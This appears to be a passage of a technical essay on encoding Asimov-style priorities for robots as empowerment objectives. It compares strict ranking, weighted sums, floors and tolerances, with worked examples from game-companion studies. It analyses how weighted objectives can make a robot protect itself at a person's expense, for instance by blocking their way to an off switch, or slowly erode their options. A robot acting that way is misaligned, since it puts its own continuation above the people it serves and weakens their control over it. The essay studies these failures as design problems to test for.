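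Applying the threshold to each person separately avoids some of this, but Huemer gives a counterexample. With a limit of 10 per cent per person, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, but he may destroy a city chosen at random from ten, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 per cent.

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2020) defends strict priority against the claim that it must give unacceptable guidance under risk. According to Martin Smith, Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a cut-off, which can vary with the stakes and the time available. The drive to the pharmacy then becomes permissible, but deliberately sacrificing a life to relieve any number of headaches is still forbidden.

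Smith adopts the idea but would keep the improbable outcomes in the model and ignore them only when ranking the options. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the cut-off is 0.001. The third outcome is negligible at first, but if the robot learns that the first did not happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01, ten times the cut-off, which a robot that had deleted that outcome from its model would not notice.

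He also warns that a cut-off could make the framework collapse. In the simulation from the previous section, for example, the robot's forecast consisted of 2,000 random paths that the human might take, each with a probability of 0.0005. With a cut-off of 0.001, a robot that treated every path as a separate outcome would ignore them all and have no forecast left. Smith proposes defining negligible outcomes by how abnormal they would be rather than how improbable they are, so a robot would need a model of what is normal.

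The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes another reply, which caps the value of everything else and gives a violation a penalty larger than that cap. If robot empowerment cannot exceed 10 bits and the penalty for a violation is equivalent to 100 bits, no gain in robot empowerment justifies a certain violation, but a large enough gain can justify a risk of less than 10 per cent.

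These replies help most with events that either happen or don't, such as a death, and help little with the choice between A and B. The human's extra hundredth of a bit is a tiny but nearly certain gain, so the robot can't ignore it as improbable. A fixed penalty for violations doesn't fit either, because a loss of empowerment can be arbitrarily small. If the designer instead penalizes the robot for each bit lost, a small enough loss becomes worth accepting to save a robot, and the priority is no longer strict.

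### The scratch and the robots

Salge and Polani test the laws with a thought experiment. A robot can either give one human a minor injury, such as a scratch, or allow every robot on earth, all of them peaceful, to be destroyed. Read strictly, the laws require it to allow the destruction. They think that some harms must be so negligible that it would be better to inflict one than to send the world back to a robotic "Stone Age".

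Most readers will probably agree, but the case combines two possible faults. The robot may be wrong to put humans strictly first, or it may be right to do so but wrong about what is good for humans. Salge and Polani's reasons all concern what is good for humans. Without robots, people would have none to carry out their commands, fewer people would be rescued from danger, and rebuilding would take a great deal of work. They argue that a robot that looked far enough ahead would accept the scratch for people's sake. Their version is therefore an objection to looking only a short way ahead, and it doesn't show that putting humans strictly first is wrong.

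Testing strictness alone requires a case without those consequences. Suppose the robots are on a distant moon, and no human will ever use them, miss them or be worse off without them. Someone who would still inflict the scratch to save them must think that robots matter for their own sake, and so has a reason to reject strict priority. Anyone else can keep strict priority, provided the robot can predict consequences far enough ahead.

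The example also changes when the robot measures empowerment. A scratch barely affects a person's empowerment, so the two options may tie on that term. The robot would then choose by the lower-ranked terms and inflict the scratch, even if it put human empowerment strictly first. It would reach Salge and Polani's preferred answer only because empowerment doesn't account for pain. A fair translation needs a harm that reduces the person's empowerment, such as blocking their way for a second.

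Salge and Polani describe a less extreme case from a computer game, in which two enemies threatened the player and a companion character at the same time. The companion, which used a weighted sum and looked two steps ahead, first escaped its own death, letting the player take minor damage. It then rescued the player and finally dealt with its own attacker. This breaks the order of the Three Laws, but Salge and Polani point out that a player might gladly give up one life point to keep a companion. They add that this is only worthwhile if the companion is right that one shot will do no serious damage.

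### What strict priority protects

The argument for strict priority is that no gain for the robot can make up for a loss to the human. This matters more as robots become more capable. A robot with more limbs, or with control of other machines, can have far more empowerment than a person, and the total across a thousand robots can be enormous. If the designer uses a weighted sum, a large enough total outweighs a person's loss of everything they can do. Strict priority prevents this without requiring the designer to guess in advance how large the total might become.

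Strict priority also limits the damage from mistakes in the lower terms. If a fault makes the robot compute its own empowerment as 4,000 bits instead of 4, it will still not give up any human empowerment to protect itself. The designer also does not have to decide how many bits of robot empowerment one bit of human empowerment is worth, which has no obvious answer.

The guarantee covers only the average human empowerment that the robot computes. If the robot can give a person either a guaranteed 2.99 bits or a gamble with equal chances of 6 bits and zero, it takes the gamble, because the average is 3 bits. It therefore accepts a 50 per cent chance of leaving the person unable to affect anything. The strict ranking does not prevent this, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both in human empowerment, the top-ranked term.

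## Weighting the terms instead of ranking them

A weighted sum lets every term affect every decision, but a gain for the robot can then outweigh a human loss, and the designer has to choose the weights. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-game companion whose behaviour came from a weighted sum of three empowerment terms, with weights found by experiment.

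### A companion with three duties

The companion is a non-player character, or NPC, a figure that the game controls. Most such characters follow scripts, which fail when the game produces a situation that its writers did not foresee. Guckelsberger and colleagues gave their companion no script and no goals, and judged its behaviour against three duties:

- **Player integrity:** keep the player able to continue the game, and act against anything that limits this.
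- **Support:** help the player towards their goals without getting in the way, and stay where help is possible.
- **Companion integrity:** preserve itself and its ability to act, so that it can support the player in the long term.

The order resembles that of Asimov's laws, but the second duty asks for help where Asimov asked for obedience. The companion chooses its actions by a rule called coupled empowerment maximisation:

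$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\left(\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[E^P \mid a] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[E^T \mid a] + \alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[E^C \mid a]\right)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the companion takes in state $s$. $E^P$ is the player's empowerment (human empowerment), $E^C$ is the companion's own (robot empowerment), and $E^T$ is transfer empowerment. Each $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid a]$ is the average value the companion expects after action $a$, given everything the player might do next. The weights follow the order of the duties, with 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion. The companion looks two steps ahead.

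Transfer empowerment is measured from the companion's actions to the player's perceptions, the direction that Salge and Polani argued against a year later. It rewards the companion for being where it could affect the player, whether by helping, blocking or shooting them.

The game takes place in rooms joined by corridors. The player moves first, then the companion, then the enemies, and each can take a step, shoot in the direction it faces or do nothing. The enemies always chase or shoot the player or the companion, whichever is closer, so the companion can predict them exactly. It assumes the player is equally likely to take any possible action. Guckelsberger and colleagues describe five situations.

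| Situation | What the companion did | Weights for which they report it |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy is about to shoot the player | Killed the enemy | Any player weight above 0 |
| The player leaves through a narrow corridor | Followed | Transfer weight of 0.3 or more |
| The player needs room to move | Stayed close, but at the player's corners and out of the way | Default weights |
| Enemies threaten both, and the player would survive a shot | Saved itself, then the player | Default weights |
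| Enemies threaten both, and the player would die | Sacrificed itself for the player | Default weights, and player weights above 0.5 |

The evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues mapped the value of each term across the room, watched what the companion did and published videos. They did not count successes or bring in human players. They also tuned the weights on the same situations they tested, so the results show that one set of weights can produce all five behaviours. They warn that this set might not work in another game.

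The limits in the table leave little room for adjustment. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so we can assume they add up to 1. If the weight on transfer must be at least 0.3 and the player's at least 0.5, the companion's can be at most 0.2, which is what it was before.

### Two repairs to the model

These results also depended on how the model handled health. The first version of the companion ignored wounds that did not yet restrict the player, so it protected the player only if it could look further ahead than the number of health points the player had left. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore changed the model so that a character's actions become less reliable as its health falls. A character with a fraction $\gamma$ of its full health succeeds in an action with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise the result is the same as if it had done nothing.

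This change determines how much empowerment an injury removes, sometimes with odd results. On an open grid, a healthy agent with five actions has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment. At half health it has 1 bit, and at zero health it has none. Losing the first half of its health therefore reduces its empowerment by 1.32 bits, while losing the second half, which kills it, reduces it by only 1 bit. The trade-off depends on how the model values injuries as well as on the weights, so a designer needs to check both.

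For the other repair, Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" assumption, which stopped the companion from avoiding a player who, as far as it could predict, might shoot it at any moment. When the companion averages over the player's possible actions, it leaves out any that have more than a set probability of reducing its own empowerment from above zero to zero. It still considers actions that carry a small risk of killing it, because these might benefit the player a great deal. Standing in front of the player therefore no longer reduced the companion's expected empowerment as much.

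Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. They would like to replace the all-or-nothing filter with a graded one, in which the companion considers an action more likely the more it increases empowerment. Salge and Polani suggest that trust would let a real robot concentrate on actual threats instead of guarding against malicious or negligent people.

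Malice and negligence call for different treatment, though. Few people will try to destroy a household robot, but many reverse out of a garage without looking. A robot that leaves every human action likely to destroy it out of its calculations will not move out of the way of the car.

Trust also matters more with a weighted sum than with strict priority. If human empowerment comes strictly first, a robot that expects a person to harm it still won't sacrifice any human empowerment to protect itself. With a weighted sum, it might block the person's way to the off switch, because the empowerment it expects to keep could outweigh what the person loses.

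### Why the companion saved itself first

In the fourth situation, the double threat, the companion broke Asimov's order by escaping its own death while the player was wounded. The same weights can produce both this result and the sacrifice in the fifth situation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose player, transfer and companion empowerment are 3 bits each, a wound halves the player's empowerment, and death reduces a character's empowerment to zero. Either death also reduces transfer empowerment to zero, because a dead companion cannot affect what the player perceives and a dead player perceives nothing.

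| | Companion saves itself | Companion saves the player |
|---|---|---|
| The player would be wounded | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.25 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| The player would die | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The companion will let the player be wounded, but not killed, to save itself. Its own survival counts for more than its weight of 0.2 suggests, because the transfer term depends on it too. Without that term, the totals in the first row would be 1.35 and 1.5, and the companion would die to spare the player a wound. Measuring transfer from human to robot would not remove this effect, since a destroyed robot perceives nothing either. To know how strongly a robot will protect itself, a designer therefore has to add up every term that falls to zero when the robot is destroyed.

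Salge and Polani defend the companion's choice by suggesting that the player might gladly trade a life point for a living companion. This is plausible, and many players would approve of the choice because the companion could help them later. But the formula doesn't estimate the value of that help, so it would produce the same choice even if the player were about to finish the game and needed no more of it.

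Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested two ways to avoid fixed weights in other games. One was to evolve the weights through automated play, which still requires someone to decide what counts as playing well. The other was to rank the terms, with player empowerment first, transfer second and companion empowerment third, because they thought supporting the player would lead to protecting both characters. Salge, who co-wrote both papers, had rejected that ranking by 2017.

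### What one human bit costs

With a weight of 0.5 on human empowerment and 0.2 on robot empowerment, one human bit is worth 2.5 robot bits. Suppose an action would give the robot 6 bits and cost the human 2. The robot's gain adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to the total, and the human's loss subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the robot takes the action. If the human has only 3 bits, a robot gain of more than 7.5 bits outweighs the loss of all of them.

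The same rate prevents the waste that strict priority allows. A robot with these weights would not destroy itself to give a human another hundredth of a bit of empowerment, because doing so would subtract 0.8 from the total and add only 0.005.

Because bits are logarithms, a rate in bits translates into ratios of outcomes. If every action has only one possible result, a robot with these weights will halve the number of outcomes open to a person whenever doing so multiplies its own by more than $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7. A robot that starts with few options can easily exceed that figure, for instance by moving from a cupboard into an open hall.

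A designer can limit how much the human could lose in such a trade. Let $k$ be the human weight divided by the robot weight, and let $R_{\max}$ be the highest robot empowerment the robot could compute. If the objective has only these two terms, the robot never gives up more than $R_{\max}/k$ bits of human empowerment to increase its own. If $R_{\max}$ is 10 bits, a ratio of 2.5 allows a loss of 4 bits, and a ratio of 100 allows a tenth of a bit. The limit holds only if the robot's computed empowerment never exceeds $R_{\max}$.

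Salge and Polani ask whether any distinct, non-arbitrary trade-off exists. The main obstacle is that a bit of empowerment represents different abilities in different bodies. This hardly mattered in the dungeon, because the player and the companion could take the same actions and had almost the same sensors, so a bit represented much the same ability in each.

A robot arm with seven joints, each with ten distinguishable positions, has ten million possible poses, or 23.3 bits. If the robot models a nearby person as a point that can reach 13 cells of the floor, the person has 3.7 bits. With a weight of 0.5 on the person's term and 0.2 on the robot's, the person contributes 1.85 to the total and the arm contributes 4.65. The arm contributes more because the robot's model describes the arm in detail and the person hardly at all.

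If an upgrade lets the arm hold and distinguish 20 positions per joint, the arm gains another 7 bits, although it may be no more useful to anyone. The extra bits don't affect the robot's choice between two options that both leave the arm working. But if one option would disable the arm, the robot will now sacrifice up to 2.8 more bits of human empowerment to prevent that.

The time horizon changes the rate as well. A person shut in a three-by-three room has 3.17 bits of empowerment at both two steps and ten. A robot in an open field has 3.70 bits at two steps and 7.79 at ten. With the dungeon weights held fixed, the person's empowerment contributes 1.59 to the total at either horizon, while the robot's contribution more than doubles, from 0.74 to 1.56.

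Dividing each term by the highest value its body can reach would put both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights would then compare shares of what each body can do, so a robot would not count for more just because it had more joints. But the highest value still depends on the horizon, the sensors and the range of situations that the designer considers. The designer would also have to justify treating the loss of half of a robot arm's abilities as the same kind of loss as a person losing half of theirs.

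### "Runaround" and the robot that went in circles

Asimov's own robots sometimes trade one law against another. In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are sent to a mining station on Mercury. The equipment that protects them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's map shows it circling the pool.

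Powell works out the cause. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the potentials oppose each other. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law. Donovan had given the order casually, so the Second Law potential was weak. Carbon monoxide near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger increased as Speedy approached. At some distance from the pool, the two potentials cancelled out.

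In symbols, let $w_2$ be the strength of the order and $w_3$ the strength of the Third Law. Let $P$ be the pull towards the pool, which we can take to be the same at every distance, and let $D(r)$ be the danger at distance $r$. Speedy stops approaching at the distance $r^*$ where

$$w_2 P = w_3 D(r^*)$$

The danger outweighs the order near the pool and drives the robot away, but the order outweighs the danger farther out and draws it back. The two balance at a fixed distance from the pool, so the robot can stay in balance anywhere on a circle of that radius.

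If the Second Law had ranked strictly above the Third, Speedy would have walked into the gas no matter how casually Donovan gave the order. Instead, the two laws are weighed against each other. The makers increased $w_3$ to protect an expensive machine, just as a game designer might increase $\alpha_C$. Nobody had told Speedy that the engineers' lives depended on the errand.

Donovan first tried to increase the danger. He and Powell had two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, so that Speedy would retreat far enough to take orders again. Speedy retreated, but drifted back as the gas dispersed. Powell realised that by changing the strength of either law "we can only change the position of balance". If the danger falls with the square of the distance, for example, four times as much gas doubles the radius of the circle.

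Powell then walked into the sunlight until he was in mortal danger, and called for help. Speedy hesitated but eventually carried him to safety. One of the older robots had already come to help, despite Powell's order to stay away. Powell had been certain that the First Law would override the lower two, but less certain that this would work on a robot in Speedy's condition. After recovering, Speedy fetched selenium from another pool, this time with orders to get it at all costs. The story therefore combines two systems, with a First Law that overrides everything else and two lower laws that trade against each other.

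The game companion could stall in the same way. Its own empowerment fell in the corridor, and if that had been its only term it would have stayed in the middle of the room. Transfer empowerment drew it after the player. Leaving aside the player's term, the companion enters the corridor when

$$\alpha_T\,\Delta T > \alpha_C\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta T$ is the transfer empowerment it gains by entering and $\Delta C$ is the empowerment of its own that it loses. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, a loss of 1 bit requires a gain of at least 0.67. A transfer weight that is too low has the same effect as Donovan's casual order.

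In both cases the robot judges each step by the change it brings and stops where no step looks better. This compromise is useless to the engineers because a robot that stops partway to the pool delivers no selenium. A robot that compared whole trips would weigh a short exposure to the gas against completing the errand, and would either go or refuse. Refusing might be wrong, but the engineers would have known about it within minutes.

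Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) combined the terms differently on a physical robot that followed a human co-worker. They computed the robot's empowerment, but not the human's, at points across a room. The values were high in open space and low near walls and obstacles. As the robot moved, they multiplied these values by a factor that increased with closeness to the person, and set values within one metre of the person to zero.

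The best position is therefore probably just outside that metre, where the robot has room to move. This is also a ring around a target, but here the designers wanted the robot to stop there. In the path they published, the robot went around the obstacles and finished at the same distance from the person as a position directly behind them, but with more ways to continue. Salge and Polani report that it also avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person. That is sensible if there is another way round, but otherwise the robot has the same problem as the companion with the corridor.

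Multiplying the terms changes which trade-offs the robot will accept. It will accept half the empowerment if the closeness factor more than doubles, whatever the units. Nothing can make up for a zero, so no amount of mobility justifies entering the last metre. A product is therefore useful for enforcing a safety distance but dangerous for combining human and robot empowerment, because destroying the robot would make the total zero even if the human kept everything. The robot would never sacrifice itself as long as any alternative left both of them with some empowerment.

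### Reversing the sign of the player's term

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) turned the companion into an opponent by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The default weights were 0.5 for the opponent's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer, and the opponent looked three steps ahead. This study was also qualitative and used an extended version of the same dungeon.

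With the default weights and a ranged weapon, the opponent stayed in its own part of the room and shot the player only if the player came in. When the researchers changed the player's weight to −1 and reduced the weight on the opponent's own empowerment to almost zero, it chased the player instead. They called the first character the opportunist and the second the daredevil, and recommended adjusting the weights to create different personalities. This is convenient for a game designer, but in a household robot a modest error in a weight may produce a different character, and a wrong sign may make the robot hostile.

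The transfer term stayed positive for both the companion and the opponent. It was measured from the NPC to the player, and it kept the companion close enough to help and the opponent close enough to attack. In one level, the opponent could fire turrets at the player by stepping on distant triggers, and transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers whose turrets could hit the player. A designer who uses transfer in this direction relies entirely on the player's empowerment term to make the NPC's influence benign.

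In the strangest case, the researchers gave the opponent the ability to push and heal on a platform surrounded by lava. The opponent pushed the player into the lava, then healed them enough to keep them alive but not enough for them to get back to the platform. Keeping the player alive and under its control added to the opponent's own empowerment, and a player trapped in lava had little empowerment left to subtract. When the researchers reduced the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, the opponent let the player die.

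## Setting a floor or a tolerance for human empowerment

Under strict priority, robot empowerment almost never affects the choice, because two options almost never tie on human empowerment. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) makes the general point that a lower-ranked criterion is useful only if the main one has several equally good solutions. A designer can create such ties by setting a floor, so that all options that leave the human with at least a fixed number of bits of empowerment count as equal, or a tolerance, so that all options close enough to the best one do. A designer can also keep a weighted sum and give human empowerment so much weight that the sum behaves almost like a ranking.

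These rules come from research on agents with several ranked objectives. Much of that research is in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. No published study appears to have tested the rules with human empowerment ranked above robot empowerment, so the applications to empowerment below are worked examples rather than findings.

Adding a third option to the earlier choice between A and B shows how the rules differ.

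| Option | Human empowerment | Robot empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 bits | 4 bits |
| B | 3.01 bits | 0 bits (the robot is destroyed) |
| C | 2.92 bits | 9 bits |

| Rule | Options it treats as equal for the human | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | None | B |
| Floor of 2.9 bits | A, B and C | C |
| Tolerance of 0.05 bits | A and B | A |
| Human weight 200 times the robot's | None | A |

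The robot survives under every rule except strict priority. If C were not available, it would choose A under the floor as well.

### A floor

Gábor and colleagues illustrate the floor with a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other, so it never moves and starves. Their compromise is to fix the amount of food that the donkey needs to stay alive, and then to choose the plan with the fewest thefts among those that provide this amount. The same procedure for a robot has three steps:

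1. Compute the human empowerment expected after each option, and replace any value above the floor with the floor itself.
2. Keep the options with the highest resulting value.
3. Among those, choose the option with the most robot empowerment.

Gábor and colleagues proved that a best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) exists for finite problems of this kind, under certain conditions. They tested ranked learning on noughts and crosses, with winning as the first goal and finishing quickly as the second. Against an opponent that moved at random, the program took an average of 3.28 steps to win, compared with 4.19 for a program that learned only to win. But a game has just three possible results, so many options tied on the first goal even without a floor. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports further shortcomings in learning methods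 that use thresholds, and proposes fixes.

A floor is closer to Asimov's "may not injure" than a maximised term is, because an option either reaches the floor or doesn't, and lower-ranked terms can then decide among the options that reach it. But a robot could still reduce a person's empowerment from 6 bits to 2.9, or from 64 distinguishable outcomes to about 7.5, without going below the floor. The First Law's ban on injury concerns what the robot does to somebody, so a closer translation would set the floor in each situation at the level the person would have if the robot did nothing. A designer who wants to include the law's inaction clause would also need a fixed floor, which requires the robot to help anyone who falls below it for any reason.

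Above a fixed floor, the robot has no reason to improve or even maintain the human's empowerment. It would accept the fall from 6 bits to 2.9 to gain a thousandth of a bit of its own. To detect this, a designer can start a simulated person well above the floor and offer the robot a trivial gain that reduces the person's empowerment. Another sign is that people's empowerment keeps settling just above the floor in long simulations. One remedy is to have the robot maximize a weighted sum of both empowerments above the floor, instead of its own alone.

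A robot's choice can also change abruptly when the human's empowerment is close to the floor. Suppose one option leaves the human with 2.91 bits and the robot intact, while another gives the human 3.01 bits and destroys the robot. With a floor of 2.9 bits, the robot should choose the first option. But if its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02 bits, it will judge the first option to be below the floor about 31 per cent of the time and choose to destroy itself. A designer can find these abrupt changes by varying the human's empowerment in small steps from below the floor to above it, adding realistic noise and recording where the robot's choice changes.

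Some floors are impossible to meet. On the grid, a person with five actions never has more than 2.32 bits one step ahead, so a floor of 2.9 cannot be met anywhere. Two steps ahead, the person has 3.70 bits in an open field but still only 2.32 in a long corridor. If the floor is a hard constraint, the robot has no permitted action in the corridor. Under the procedure above, it then maximises human empowerment, which again takes strict priority over its own.

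The designer can check whether the floor can be met by computing the highest human empowerment the robot could achieve in each test situation and listing the situations where that value is below the floor. The check has to cover the people the robot will serve, because someone with limited mobility may be below the floor most of the time.

### A tolerance

A tolerance doesn't require the designer to know what level is achievable, because the best available option always passes. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced their version because they found strict ranking too rigid. It rules out even "a large cost reduction for taking a minimal risk". For a robot with a tolerance of $\tau$ bits, the procedure is:

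1. Find the highest human empowerment that any option offers.
2. Keep every option within $\tau$ of it.
3. Among those, choose the option with the most robot empowerment.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a tolerance to relax an agent's obedience to norms. In its example, one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, a second scores −0.2 for violations and has a reward of 15, and a third scores −1 and has a reward of 20. Under strict priority, the agent chooses the first action. A tolerance of 0.2 is enough for it to choose the second, and a tolerance of 1 is enough for the third. The designer has to set the tolerance by expert judgement.

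Wray and colleagues tested their rule on route planning in parts of ten cities, for a car that could drive itself only on main roads. When the driver was alert, the planner ranked journey time first, with a tolerance of ten seconds, and fatigue second. It reversed the order when the driver was tired. In their published plan for Boston, the tired driver got a longer, less direct route than the alert driver, with more self-driving. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) also lets the order depend on context. A household robot could keep one order but vary the tolerance, allowing none when a person has few options left.

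A tolerance allows some loss in the top-ranked objective in order to improve a lower-ranked one. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein ranked an agent's task first and its side effects second, so the agent did its task slightly less well to reduce the side effects. If human empowerment ranks first, a tolerance means that the human loses some empowerment for the sake of a lower-ranked objective.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, open with Asimov's laws as an example of a task that is hard to express as a single reward. They apply the same kind of filter while an agent learns. They prove that some of their methods reach the strictly ranked answer if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. This result doesn't cover a tolerance large enough to save the robot. Options A and B differ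 by 0.01 bits for the human, so a tolerance small enough for the proof would still make the robot choose B.

Their experiments ranked safety first and reward second in three simulated tasks. In a grid with unsafe squares, the safest program earned no reward. At a busy road junction, every program had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues count this as failing gracefully, since the program at least improves on its second objective. The same failure would be alarming if human empowerment ranked first and robot empowerment second, because a robot that could not learn to raise human empowerment would go on to raise its own.

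A designer should therefore confirm that the robot does better than random behaviour on the human term before letting the robot term count. Even then, these methods aim at a safe policy after learning and do not guarantee safety during it. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward for agents that learn from recorded data instead of by trial and error.

### How a tolerance wears away human empowerment

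A tolerance can produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 bits and the robot has these options:

| Option | Human empowerment | Robot empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.00 bits | 4 bits |
| Y | 3.04 bits | 2 bits |
| Z | 3.08 bits | 0 bits |

The robot chooses Y over Z because the human loses only 0.04 bits. It chooses X over Y for the same reason. But it chooses Z over X because the difference of 0.08 bits exceeds the tolerance. Gábor and colleagues required their comparisons to be transitive, so an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. A fixed floor satisfies this requirement, but a tolerance doesn't. If the robot moves from Z to Y and later from Y to X, the human's total loss exceeds the tolerance.

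Losses within the tolerance can add up. If a robot reduces the human's empowerment by 0.01 bits at each of 100 steps and nothing restores it, the human loses 1 bit, or half of their options. A robot that parked its equipment slightly farther into a corridor each day could do this without ever breaking its rule, because each comparison starts from the best option still available, which the robot's earlier choices have already made worse. Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids this particular trade between human and robot empowerment because it contains no term for the latter.

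For agents that plan ahead, Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Once learning is complete, the agent's expected total of the top-ranked reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With a tolerance of 0.01 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on total loss is 1. Wray and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse. The designer chooses an acceptable total loss, $\delta$, and allows a loss of $(1-\gamma)\delta$ at each step. With a total of 0.05 and the same discount factor, the robot may give up 0.0005 at each step.

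Both limits apply to a discounted sum over time, not to the empowerment the person has at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps ahead gets less than a ten-thousandth of its full weight, so a plan can satisfy the limit and still leave the person badly off later. The limits also don't cover Salge and Polani's greedy procedure, which compares only the states that immediately follow each action. If a person started with 3 bits of empowerment, a greedy robot that took away 0.01 bits at each step would leave them with none after 300 steps.

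Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, apply a single tolerance to the whole plan, measured from the start. They note that dividing it among the steps restricts the agent too much and can produce plans arbitrarily worse than the best one. A single tolerance stops the erosion only if it carries over when the robot replans. If the robot replanned every minute with a fresh tolerance each time, the erosion would return.

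To detect erosion, a designer can run a simulation for thousands of steps, then repeat it from the same starting point with the tolerance set to zero. If the human ends up with less empowerment in the first run, the tolerance probably caused the loss. Comparing the human's final empowerment with its starting value would be misleading, because any loss from the person choosing to walk into a smaller room would be attributed to the robot.

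Another weakness of an allowance for the whole plan is that it limits only the average loss. In an example from Miura and colleagues, the top-ranked cost is 0 on one path and 1 on the other. With an allowance of 0.3, the best plan takes the second path 30 per cent of the time, because the average cost is then exactly 0.3. By the same reasoning, a robot with an allowance of 0.05 bits could take an action that removes all 3 bits of a person's empowerment, provided it did so only once in 60 times.

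A floor on average empowerment allows similar gambles, so a designer should record the lowest human empowerment across many runs as well as the average. If the lowest values are unacceptable, the designer can limit the probability that a person's empowerment falls below the floor, although this reintroduces the problems with risk thresholds that Huemer described.

### Large gaps between the weights

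As with rounded values, a weighted sum can enforce strict priority if a violation of the higher term has a minimum size and the lower terms have a maximum. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this method for an assistant that must accept correction and shutdown. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in descending order of priority: deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness at its task.

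The condition on the last two weights shows how the gaps work. The task reward must lie between $-B$ and $B$, so it can change by at most $2B$. If $\alpha_4$ is the weight on low impact, $\alpha_5$ the weight on the task and $|c_{\min}|$ the size of the impact penalty, the condition is

$$\alpha_4\,|c_{\min}| > 2B\,\alpha_5$$

The penalty then outweighs anything the assistant could gain on its task. If $B$ is 1 and the penalty is 0.5, the weight on low impact must be more than four times the weight on the task. If the penalty is 0.001, it must be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task.

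Nayebi proves that with suitable gaps, an assistant that maximises this total in a one-round game will always wait for the human, leave the off switch working and tell the truth. If the assistant has learned the terms imperfectly and plans imperfectly, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the combined error, and the constant shrinks as the gaps widen. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds. The proofs concern formal models, and none of the five terms is empowerment.

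If human empowerment is not rounded, losses of it can be arbitrarily small, so no finite ratio between the weights on human and robot empowerment will protect a person from every loss. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which a single reward cannot represent an agent's preferences and the agent needs two, one ranked above the other.

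A floor removes this difficulty because it turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no condition. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes how to transform an agent's own values so that permission always takes precedence, partly by requiring forbidden actions to score below the best permitted one. A designer could achieve this by giving an option 1 point for reaching the floor and adding $R/(1+R)$, which is always less than 1, where $R$ is robot empowerment. With a floor of 2.9 bits, A scores 1.8 and B scores 1. An option that left the human with 2.8 bits would score less than 1 even if it gave the robot 400 bits.

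Without a floor, a large gap between the weights only limits the human's loss, as in any weighted sum of the two terms. With a ratio of 200 and at most 10 bits for the robot, the human can lose at most 0.05 bits in any one choice, the same as the tolerance in the earlier example. But the robot must now gain 200 times as much as the human loses, whereas the tolerance would allow the full 0.05-bit loss for almost no gain. In the choice between A and B, the robot survives at any ratio below 400.

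A gap also limits the human's cumulative loss better than a tolerance does. If the robot only makes changes that increase the weighted total, all its changes together cannot reduce the human's empowerment by more than 0.05 bits, because its own empowerment can rise by at most 10 bits. The loss can exceed that if something else keeps reducing the robot's empowerment and the robot keeps restoring it by reducing the human's. A battery that runs down every day could cause this, so a designer should simulate many cycles of discharge and recharging.

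If a fault made the robot compute its own empowerment as 4,000 bits, the limit would rise to 20 bits, but a tolerance would still hold the loss in that choice to 0.05. The designer can cap the robot's term in the software and test the cap with extremely high values.

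## Deciding whether the robot needs a term of its own

A robot that maximises only human empowerment still has a reason to protect itself if people will need its help later. Salge and Polani conjecture that obedience and self-preservation would both follow from this objective if the robot looked far enough ahead. If they are right, a designer could drop the two lower terms and would not have to rank or weight them.

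### Looking further ahead

The conjecture is based on the claim that people build robots to have more options themselves. A robot that responds reliably extends what people can do, and staying in working order lets it keep doing so. On this view, transfer empowerment and robot empowerment are short-term stand-ins for long-term human empowerment.

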